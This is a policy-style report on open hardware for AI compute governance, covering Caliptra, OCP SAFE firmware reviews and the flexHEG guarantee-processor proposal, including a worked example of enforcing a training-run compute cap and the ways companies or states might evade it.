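Caliptra would be more useful to a regulator if the governance module were also open and had a reproducible build. Caliptra could report the module's hash separately, and the regulator could compare it with the hash of a build made from the public source. The surrounding GPU firmware could stay closed, with the regulator seeing only its hash, as long as the hardware kept it from interfering with the module.

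### Where the open block ends

Caliptra's specification leaves each vendor to do the physical work of building the block into its chip. The table shows how the published design connects to the vendor's chip.

| Element | Published by the project | Supplied or controlled by the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Caliptra's processor, encryption engines and key storage | The memory blocks, the noise source for random numbers, and the rest of the chip |
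| Interfaces | The mailbox through which other parts of the chip send commands to Caliptra | Which parts of the chip may use it, and the hashes they send |
| Fuses, the memory that a factory can write only once | What each value means and how Caliptra uses it | The values, including the encrypted secret and the lowest firmware version allowed |
| Keys | How Caliptra derives its keys | The firmware signing key, the debugging keys, and the certificate authority that vouches for each new chip |
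| Firmware | Caliptra's read-only code and the firmware it loads | The chip's own start-up code and everything that runs the GPU |
| Physical protection | Recommended defences | Shielding, layout, testing and certification |

The vendor still has the most important keys, but Caliptra gives the owner two ways to limit the vendor's power. One is that Caliptra's firmware must carry the owner's signature as well as the vendor's, so an owner can refuse an update by not signing it. The owner can't run their own firmware, though, because the vendor would also have to sign it. Slides from Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, describe the rule as "vendor authored firmware only". OpenTitan owners, by contrast, can run firmware they have written themselves.

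Requiring two signatures would suit a governance rule, because if a regulator held the second key, neither the regulator nor the chipmaker could change the code alone. The regulator would then have nearly the power over firmware that Baker and colleagues suggested for a verifying party. But the owner would lose its veto over bad updates unless the founders added a third signature.

The owner's other protection is the random data that goes into the second secret. A factory that kept a copy of a chip's unique secret, or a thief who stole one, could use it to impersonate the chip. To guard against this, the owner can write up to 32 bytes of fresh random data into the chip on delivery. Producing the chip's new identity then requires both the factory's secret and the owner's data. The protection depends on careful registration, because the chip uses its factory identity to vouch for the new one,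 and a thief who already has the secret could try to register a false identity at that moment. A regulator could register each chip's new identity in the same way.

Data-centre operators want still more independence from vendors' keys. At OCP's October 2026 summit, engineers from Google and AMD were due to present a standard way for operators and their tenants to install their own identity certificates, according to the programme published by CHIPS Alliance (2026).

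Caliptra's specification covers attacks through power consumption, radio emissions and heat, but it excludes any attack that opens the chip's package or strips its layers. This is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own servers, but a government trying to escape a limit on its own chips could open as many of them as it liked in a well-equipped laboratory.

### Which products contain it

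Caliptra has taken longer to reach products than its founders planned. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that Google and Microsoft were aiming to put it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD to follow soon after. In April 2024, Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* expected the first chips in 2026. In October 2025, Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" but named no products.

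The version 2.0 specification describes Caliptra as a firm commitment for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, but it doesn't name a model that a customer could buy and examine. The clearest named example is a security and control chip for servers from Axiado, a much smaller company, which offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option. This shows that a chipmaker can build Caliptra into a product, but it doesn't show whether many customers use it.

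The specification's list of commitments includes no Nvidia products, and the company has not publicly confirmed Caliptra in any accelerator. The claim in the SemiAnalysis article's subtitle that the block would be in every chip from all four founders was at best premature. Nvidia may have included Caliptra without announcing it, or it may see little reason to replace its own root of trust, which already works with its attestation service. Customers might be able to check, because Caliptra puts its name in the certificates it generates.

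Nvidia is still listed in the version 2.0 specification, alongside AMD and Microsoft, as a contributor under the specification's licence. It is evidently willing to help publish a security design under its own name, which makes it harder to argue that the company objects to open security hardware in principle. But contributing to a design commits Nvidia to much less than building that design into its most valuable chips.

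### Why competitors agreed

According to SemiAnalysis, Caliptra started with Microsoft and Google each wanting their own kind of root of trust in the chips they designed and the chips they bought. AMD, which sold to both, tried to bring them together. Otherwise, a supplier like AMD might have had to build and test a separate security block for every large customer, and the customers would have had to check a different one from every supplier.

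As with OpenTitan, the companies gave up little by sharing, because customers rarely choose a chip for its root of trust. Hemaprabhu Jayanna of AMD told the launch audience that Caliptra was "not a story of differentiation". The specification keeps the block's functions to a minimum, partly so that the companies could agree on them and partly to make it feasible to publish the code. Companies can build extra functions outside the block and keep them secret. ABI Research concluded in December 2025 that Caliptra was displacing proprietary roots of trust but still left room for them.

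Sharing also divides the work of checking the design among companies. Bryankel says that engineers from the founding companies test each release and that outside firms verify parts of it mathematically. The project publishes the tests and their results. Every chipmaker will eventually have to move to quantum-resistant signatures, which is a large job, and the founders could do it once. But a flaw in the shared block could affect several companies' chips at the same time.

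The same reasons would make Caliptra an awkward place for a governance rule. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft warned that good security technology often gets worse as managers add other functions to it, and said the founders wanted to keep Caliptra "very clean and lean". A compute meter or a licence check is at least close to the kind of addition he had in mind. A regulator would probably do better to put the rule in a separate module and use Caliptra only to identify that module. The founders' agreement also depended on buyers wanting a shared design, and no hyperscaler has an obvious reason to ask AMD and Nvidia for one that limits its own computing.

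### Pressure from the largest buyers

SemiAnalysis made a stronger claim after speaking to "a few engineers" at the 2022 summit. It wrote that Microsoft and Google would clearly require Caliptra in all the computing, networking, memory and storage-controller chips supplied to their data centres. A chipmaker that refused would lose two of the world's largest customers.

The article doesn't name the engineers or quote a contract or public policy from either company, so this is evidence of what some participants expected, not of a rule in force. The specification's stated aim is similarly to define functions that "must be implemented" in the chips of any device in a cloud platform, but that wording doesn't show that anyone would refuse to buy products without them.

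Later events fit a softer kind of pressure. The drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm worked with Microsoft and Google on the drive-encryption system in version 2.1. Storage makers have good reason to follow their biggest customers' preferences, because a cloud company can buy similar drives from someone else. It has far fewer alternatives to Nvidia's accelerators. Hyperscalers still buy Nvidia's GPUs in very large numbers, though there is no public sign that the GPUs contain Caliptra. If Google and Microsoft do require it, they may have exempted Nvidia or given it more time, or Nvidia may have complied quietly.

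Buyers' influence on governance firmware would probably vary in the same way. Hyperscalers could push for an open module more effectively than a small customer such as tiny corp, but they would have the least leverage over Nvidia, whose chips matter most. A government that controls export licences doesn't have this problem, because Nvidia can't get those licences from anyone else.

### Reviewing closed firmware without publishing it

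Caliptra leaves the vendor's firmware closed, so OCP has a second programme for checking it, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (SAFE), launched in October 2023. Under SAFE, an approved laboratory reads a vendor's secret source code and signs a short public report. Google's private review of AMD's firmware was similar, but SAFE lets many customers rely on one review. Engineers from Google and Microsoft contributed to SAFE's first draft.

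The Open Compute Project (OCP) sets out the rules in *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023). The vendor chooses a laboratory from the approved list, and the two agree on what to examine. The laboratory reads the source code, mostly by hand, and reports any flaws. The vendor fixes what it can, and the laboratory checks the fixes. The vendor then gets a detailed report, usually kept under a confidentiality agreement, and OCP publishes the short report.

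The short report identifies the vendor and the device, gives the firmware's hash, summarises the scope of the review and lists vulnerabilities with a severity score for each. The hash lets customers use SAFE together with Caliptra. If a chip attests the hash in the laboratory's signed report, a customer knows that the chip loaded the version the laboratory reviewed, not a later one that nobody outside the vendor has seen.

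The most basic of the three levels of review covers the source code and the start-up process. The next adds the trust boundaries between parts of the system, and the deepest adds physical attacks. A vendor can choose the deepest review for a GPU's root of trust and a lighter one for other processors on the same chip. IOActive (2026), a company that sells SAFE reviews, recommends that reviewers of a root of trust also read its RTL and test the hardware.

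OCP has tried to keep the laboratories honest. A new laboratory spends a year on probation, and OCP gives the most weight to its sample reports when deciding whether to approve it. A laboratory may not be controlled by the vendor it is reviewing or have ties to a firm that sells ways to exploit flaws. OCP can suspend a laboratory for serious mistakes, such as approving firmware that contains a built-in password.

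The vendor still has a great deal of control. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) explain in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* that reviews have no pass or fail result and that the laboratory publishes nothing until the vendor asks. All three work for NCC Group, one of the approved laboratories. A vendor that dislikes the findings can therefore keep them private, but that firmware then gets no SAFE endorsement. The vendor can also delay publication of unrepaired flaws, or of the whole report, typically for up to 90 days. The laboratory's main power is to refuse to issue a short report if the vendor didn't give it enough information.

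A SAFE report has also traditionally shown little more than that a review took place. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a newer set of OCP requirements, S.O.L.I.D., which vendors can follow from the design stage. A laboratory reviewing firmware could report whether the firmware meets those requirements.

| | SAFE review | Published source with a reproducible build |
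|---|---|---|
| Who can read the code | The laboratory that the vendor chose | Anyone |
| What competitors learn | The scope of the review and a summary of any listed flaws | How the firmware works |
| What the public can check | That the laboratory signed a report for this hash | What the code does, and that it produces the shipped binary |
| Whom a reader must trust | The laboratory's skill and honesty, and the vendor to have shown it the right code | Whichever reviewers the reader prefers, or nobody, if the reader can study the code alone |
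| What an update requires | A new report, after the laboratory has examined the changes | Anyone who relies on the code can examine the changes |

One of OCP's stated aims is to reduce the "competitive objections" that stop vendors from sharing source code. SAFE addresses most of them because it protects trade secrets and doesn't require a vendor to support a public project. A vendor might still need permission to show a laboratory code that belongs to a third party, but this is easier to get than permission to publish the code.

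SAFE is less well suited to exposing a kill switch that a vendor added on purpose. The framework asks laboratories to describe functions for remote updates, management, and "command and control", so a competent reviewer should notice one. But the short report only has to list the scope and the vulnerabilities. If a shutdown function worked as the vendor intended, the laboratory might describe it in the confidential report without counting it as a vulnerability, and the public would not learn of it. OCP could fix this by requiring the short report to list such functions, which would reveal very little of a vendor's design.

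A rival government would have a more basic objection, because it would have to trust a laboratory the chipmaker chose from a list drawn up by a largely American industry group. If the government chose the laboratory, the chipmaker would have the same worries Nvidia would have had about a Chinese review of its source code.

A vendor can commission a private-style review and still publish the code and the full results, as the Caliptra project has done. Microsoft commissioned NCC Group (2023) to audit Caliptra's firmware under SAFE, and NCC Group published its full report as well as the short one. Because the source code is public, readers who doubt the laboratory can check its work. A chipmaker could do the same for a governance module and use an ordinary SAFE review for the closed firmware around it. The laboratory would then have one specific question to answer, which is whether the closed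 firmware can switch off the module or change what the module measures.

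## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: what open governance firmware would ask of a chipmaker

Caliptra can identify the code on a chip, but it doesn't check what the chip computes. A proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would add a second open processor to check the computation. The idea came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. He developed it with his colleague Nora Ammann; James Petrie, who designed offline licensing; and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

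### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the chip would pass this processor, which would work as follows:

1. It reads the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip, and some of the chip's internal state.
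2. It checks this information against a claim, for example that a company trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations.
3. If the claim is true, it signs a certificate that reveals only the result. The owner can show the certificate to a regulator or another government.
4. In a stricter configuration, it also blocks work that would break a rule.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys. The same circuit could also destroy the AI chip.

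The processor would accept new firmware only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it, say three governments out of five. It could also block the chip unless an update arrived every three months. This would be close to a kill switch, although several governments would share control of it.

Dalrymple originally hoped to avoid that danger with a device that would enforce its rules without reporting to anyone. Permanent limits on future rules would stop governments from adding surveillance later. Petrie and colleagues now think this design is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. It would need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update, and a definition of "backdoor" or "kill switch" precise enough for that layer to apply. They conclude that the best way to keep the spirit of the original is to use the device mainly for verification, with no forced updates.

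### Why rules between states need open code

Within one country, a regulator can ask cloud companies what their customers are doing. Rival states may have no third party they would all trust with that information. The guarantee processor would take that party's place, so each state would need to know that nothing in the processor would let anyone spy on or sabotage its chips, or let another state cheat. Chip owners would also want to know what each update did. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that owners could compile updates themselves from the public source code.

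A chipmaker should have much less to lose by opening the guarantee processor than by opening an accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that the processor can be smaller, simpler and slower than an accelerator, so a company could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. OpenTitan and Caliptra support this argument.

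Aarne and Petrie (2025) say in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that existing commercial security modules would probably not satisfy rival states. Chipmakers rush to release products before their competitors do, which leaves less time for security testing, and most buyers can't judge the results. The security functions may also depend so heavily on the maker's other closed systems that nobody else could copy them separately.

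Publishing the design might not be enough either. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two public encryption standards. They suggest that designers from rival states could work together and justify every choice to each other. If that failed, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. But either bloc could lock the device by making its processor disagree on purpose.

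Opponents could also search the published code for mistakes. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) cited a US military research project from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs. Researchers have found flaws in OpenTitan, which suggests that this standard is hard to reach.

The enclosure's design may be harder to make public than the code. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, in April 2025. IBM and Private Machines sold them, and neither company had published much about its defences, because hardware designers often rely on secrecy to slow attackers down. A fully open flexHEG could not rely on secrecy in this way.

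### From changed firmware to the Interlock

How much a chipmaker would have to do depends on where the governance code runs. The quickest option is ordinary software on the server, with attestation to show which program started. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on this in 2025, using keys in the CPU and GPU to sign a record of how a developer trained a model. An auditor can check the record, but the developer can still run other software that keeps no record.

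New firmware on an existing GPU could monitor the work much more closely. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small RISC-V cores. Some of these make up the GSP, which can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Petrie and colleagues say governments should encourage companies to open modules like the GSP. Given Nvidia's reasons for keeping the GSP's firmware closed, it would be more realistic to ask for a small open program on a separate core.

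Firmware also depends on the chip's existing physical defences. An attacker can load altered code and disturb the chip's voltage as it checks the code's signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept the code. The attacker would have to repeat this on each chip, but a government might be willing to.

Another approach is to replace a part near the GPU. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which carries data between servers. Other companies can make these cards, so this approach would require less help from Nvidia. Amazon, for example, puts its own cards into Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. However, hyperscalers have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be expensive to replace. A server's management module would be easier to swap, but the main flow of data doesn't pass through it, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

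The guarantee processor could also go inside the accelerator, either on the main piece of silicon or on a small one beside it. This is the most secure place for it because an owner would find it very difficult to alter signals that never leave the chip. It also requires the most from the chipmaker, which would have to add the processor to each new design.

Petrie and Aarne's "Interlock" is a component that sits directly on the accelerator's data path. In the full design, all data and instructions enter the accelerator through the Interlock, so it can monitor or block everything without relying on details of the accelerator's internal workings. It could be part of the accelerator, the memory or the network card.

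The table compares the options. Some entries in the second column are inferences from how each design works.

| Option | What the chipmaker must do or disclose | What it can keep secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with attestation | Protect the attestation keys; publish the report format and reference measurements | Firmware and circuits | The owner can run different software |
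| New firmware on an existing chip | Sign the module, or let the chip accept other parties' signatures; document the counters it reads and the commands that stop the chip | Circuits, and other firmware if the hardware isolates the module | Auditors have to trust the closed chip around it |
| Replacement network card or management module | Document the connectors and data formats; let the new part read the GPU's memory | Almost all of the accelerator's design | Some data takes other routes |
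| Guarantee processor inside the accelerator | Give up silicon area; connect the processor to data paths and counters; publish its RTL and explain the connections | The circuits that do the computing | Takes years, and inspectors can't easily reach it |
| Interlock on every data path | Route all data and instructions through it; disclose the link formats; give it control of the encryption keys | The accelerator's internal operation | Has to keep up with very fast links |

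An Interlock that encrypts data needs more computing power the closer it is to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the link towards the wider network would take computing power equal to about 0.5 per cent of an H100's capacity. Encrypting NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, would take about 3 per cent, and encrypting the link to the GPU's main memory about 11 per cent. They guess that data-centre owners would normally accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent, or 5 per cent if regulations required it. Judging by these figures, which don't measure quite the same thing, owners would probably be reluctant to accept monitoring of all memory traffic.

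### Time and cost

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were planning. By their estimates, the most secure version could not be ready by then. They estimate one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerators, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for the most advanced AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a chipmaker that had started in April 2025 would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Changed firmware or added parts could be ready in two to four years, but only if they were easy to integrate.

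They think an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their plan divides the labour roughly like this:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2–10 |
| Study of existing network cards | 2–4 |
| Open design for the guarantee processor | 10–40 |
| System for recording and checking what accelerators do | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of basic rules | 4 |
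| Research on more complicated rules | 10 or more |

This adds up to about 50 to 90 person-years, or more if the complicated rules prove difficult. Even $100 million would be less than 0.1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2026, so the development budget is unlikely to be the company's main objection. A small extra cost per chip would matter much more because it would recur with every sale.

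### An illustration: a cap on one training run

The numbers in this example are invented. A treaty caps any training run at 10^24 operations. A company trains a model on 1,000 chips, each of which can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice.

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

To apply the cap, the guarantee processors need a count of operations, a clock and an identity for each chip. Petrie and Aarne describe how they could combine the counts:

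1. Each chip switches off and on again to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor chooses a new session identity and sets its own count to zero.
2. The count goes up as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, it attaches a log. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For a chip already listed, it keeps the higher count.
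5. The processor adds up the counts in its log. In this example, it stops the run when the total reaches 10^24.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first chip added the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 operations. Keeping a separate entry for each chip avoids this, and at about 30 bytes per entry, a log for 1,000 chips would take about 30 kilobytes.

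The company might try to evade the cap by stopping early, saving the model and feeding it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the rule could require an auditor to approve data from outside, or make the company wait before using it. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the cap is 10^26 operations and the delay is three months, so a company that wanted to reach 10^27 by restarting would need at least 30 months. The processors would use the clock to enforce the delay.

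Honest companies also have to restart training runs. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. At the same rate, the run in this example would have about 16 interruptions. After each one, the company would reload a saved copy of the model. The copy would need to include a signed log of the operations already used, or the total would reset every time.

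A chipmaker could publish all the code for these steps. The code adds numbers, compares them and checks signatures, and it contains nothing about how the chip multiplies matrices or schedules work.

### Public code that relies on a private counter

The weak point is the count in the second step. Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor can keep an accurate count of the operations its accelerator performs. They suggest reading the chip's performance counters, examining the programs sent to the chip, or estimating the number from power use. On an Nvidia GPU, both the counters and the firmware that reads them are closed.

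If a counter records only a fraction *r* of the operations, the public code will stop the run after 10^24 ÷ *r* operations instead of 10^24.

| Share of operations counted | Operations completed when the code stops the run | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 × 10^24 | 29 days |
| 80% | 1.25 × 10^24 | 36 days |
| 50% | 2 × 10^24 | 58 days |
| 10% | 10 × 10^24 | 289 days |

In every row, the rule's code could be flawless and the counter still wrong. Anyone could rebuild the code from source, and attestation would confirm that the chip was running it, but neither check would reveal the counter's error.

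The error could be accidental, since a counter might miss a new type of calculation. O'Gara and colleagues recommend storing such values in memory that only one intended component can read or write. This would stop other firmware from resetting the count but would not fix a counter that was wrong from the start.

A regulator could do without the counter by assuming that every chip always runs at full speed. In the example, 1,000 chips at full speed would reach 10^24 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The rule would then need only a clock, the number of chips and their top speed, which buyers can test for themselves. Offline licensing similarly counts clock cycles. But the company in the example would have to stop after actually performing 4 × 10^23 operations, when the cap is 10^24. If the regulator raised the limit to compensate, a company that used its chips more efficiently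 could exceed 10^24. Governments could therefore have a rough rule without a trustworthy counter, though a counter would make it more precise.

Petrie and Aarne also consider software that recognises forbidden work from its general pattern, without an exact count. Unless the recognition method was secret, a state could keep changing its program until the software allowed it. Nvidia's mining limiter had the same problem. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that secrecy would not suit agreements that depend on openness.

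### Checking the counter

Power meters provide a check independent of the accelerator's firmware, and owners would find it hard to falsify the readings without physical changes. If the counters showed that the chips were nearly idle while they drew almost full power, an inspector would have good reason to investigate. But different calculations use different amounts of energy, so power readings would probably catch a tenfold error much more reliably than a 20 per cent one.

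Network traffic shows which chips are working together, so it helps catch a company that passes off one large job as several small ones. It doesn't show how many operations each chip performs, and an Interlock in the network card would miss the data that GPUs exchange over NVLink inside a rack. The 1,000 chips in the example would fill about 14 NVL72 racks, and the cards would capture only the traffic between racks. Baker and colleagues add that a malicious chip could exchange data without logging it, or a malicious CPU could send unlogged instructions to an uncompromised AI chip.

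The guarantee processor could also repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. If it rechecked one in every 192 steps that the accelerator declared, an accelerator that gave false results for 100 steps would have about a 59 per cent chance of escaping notice. With 1,000 false steps, the chance would fall to about 0.5 per cent. This is a strong test of declared work, but it can't detect undeclared work, so inspectors would still need power readings or complete control of the data paths.

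Monitoring closer to the memory would make it harder to hide work. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a small open-source chip underneath the accelerator's memory stacks, where it could monitor all the memory traffic. Companies such as Samsung make these stacks, so Nvidia might not have to design the chip itself, but it would still have to build accelerators that worked with the new memory.

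A simpler test is to run a calculation of known size. Multiplying two square matrices with 10,000 rows each takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, and the counter should rise by that amount. Any buyer could do this, but the counter might be accurate only during tests. Petrie and Aarne mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests.

An independent laboratory could look for such a trick by reading the counter's RTL under a confidentiality agreement, as laboratories do with closed firmware for OCP SAFE. It would need to see the circuits around the counter, but not the whole accelerator. Nvidia could accept this more easily than publishing the RTL, but a rival state might not trust the laboratory. Petrie and colleagues imagine governments eventually sharing design documents with experts from rival states and taking sample chips apart to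 check them. Nvidia would then have to show part of its accelerator to experts from a country whose companies compete with it.

A guarantee processor would be easiest for outsiders to inspect if it were a separate chip beside the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues preferred this design in 2024 because auditors can see the chip's connections more clearly than those of a processor inside closed silicon. But smugglers could take accelerators before anyone fitted the extra chip. A chipmaker could prevent this by designing each accelerator not to run without its own guarantee processor, but that would require another change to the accelerator, which inspectors would also have to check.

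For a compute cap, the most practical combination is probably an open guarantee processor, an outside power meter and a confidential review of the counter. The chipmaker could publish the complete rule and show only a few reviewers the small part of the accelerator that produces the count. The public would still have to trust those reviewers for an exact count, but the clock and the power meter would limit how far a falsified count could be from the true one.

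### Prototypes and chipmakers

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from ordinary parts, with open hardware and software. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, a flexHEG prototype was using detailed power measurements. Such a device measures the accelerator from outside, so it can work without a chipmaker's help but doesn't solve the problem of the private counter.

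ARIA paid for the 2025 studies, but the $10 million to $100 million programme was only a proposal. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, linked flexHEG to hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. Attackers with enough time can photograph a chip, modify it and extract its secrets, so the speakers saw reliable destruction as an important part of the defence. Adding capacitors that burn out the chip would not require the chipmaker to redesign its main silicon. Spreading fuses throughout the chip would be very effective, but the chipmaker would have to include them in the design from the start.

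Petrie and Aarne wrote their plan for an outside group, without relying on a commitment from any accelerator company. They thought chipmakers' help could greatly speed up the work, and that installing flexHEG in major data centres would need substantial cooperation from chipmakers or data-centre owners. Nvidia's 2025 objection to kill switches would clearly apply to a version that could stop a chip, but less clearly to one that only signed certificates at the owner's request.

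Commercial demand could produce some of the parts anyway. AI companies need encrypted links, attestation and better physical protection to stop thieves from copying their models. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions of flexHEG to build on such products. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue that verification would also let governments allow wider access to powerful AI without giving up security. That could open more export markets. But a chipmaker could sell model protection with closed firmware, so a government that wanted to read the code would have to make access to it a condition of the export licence.
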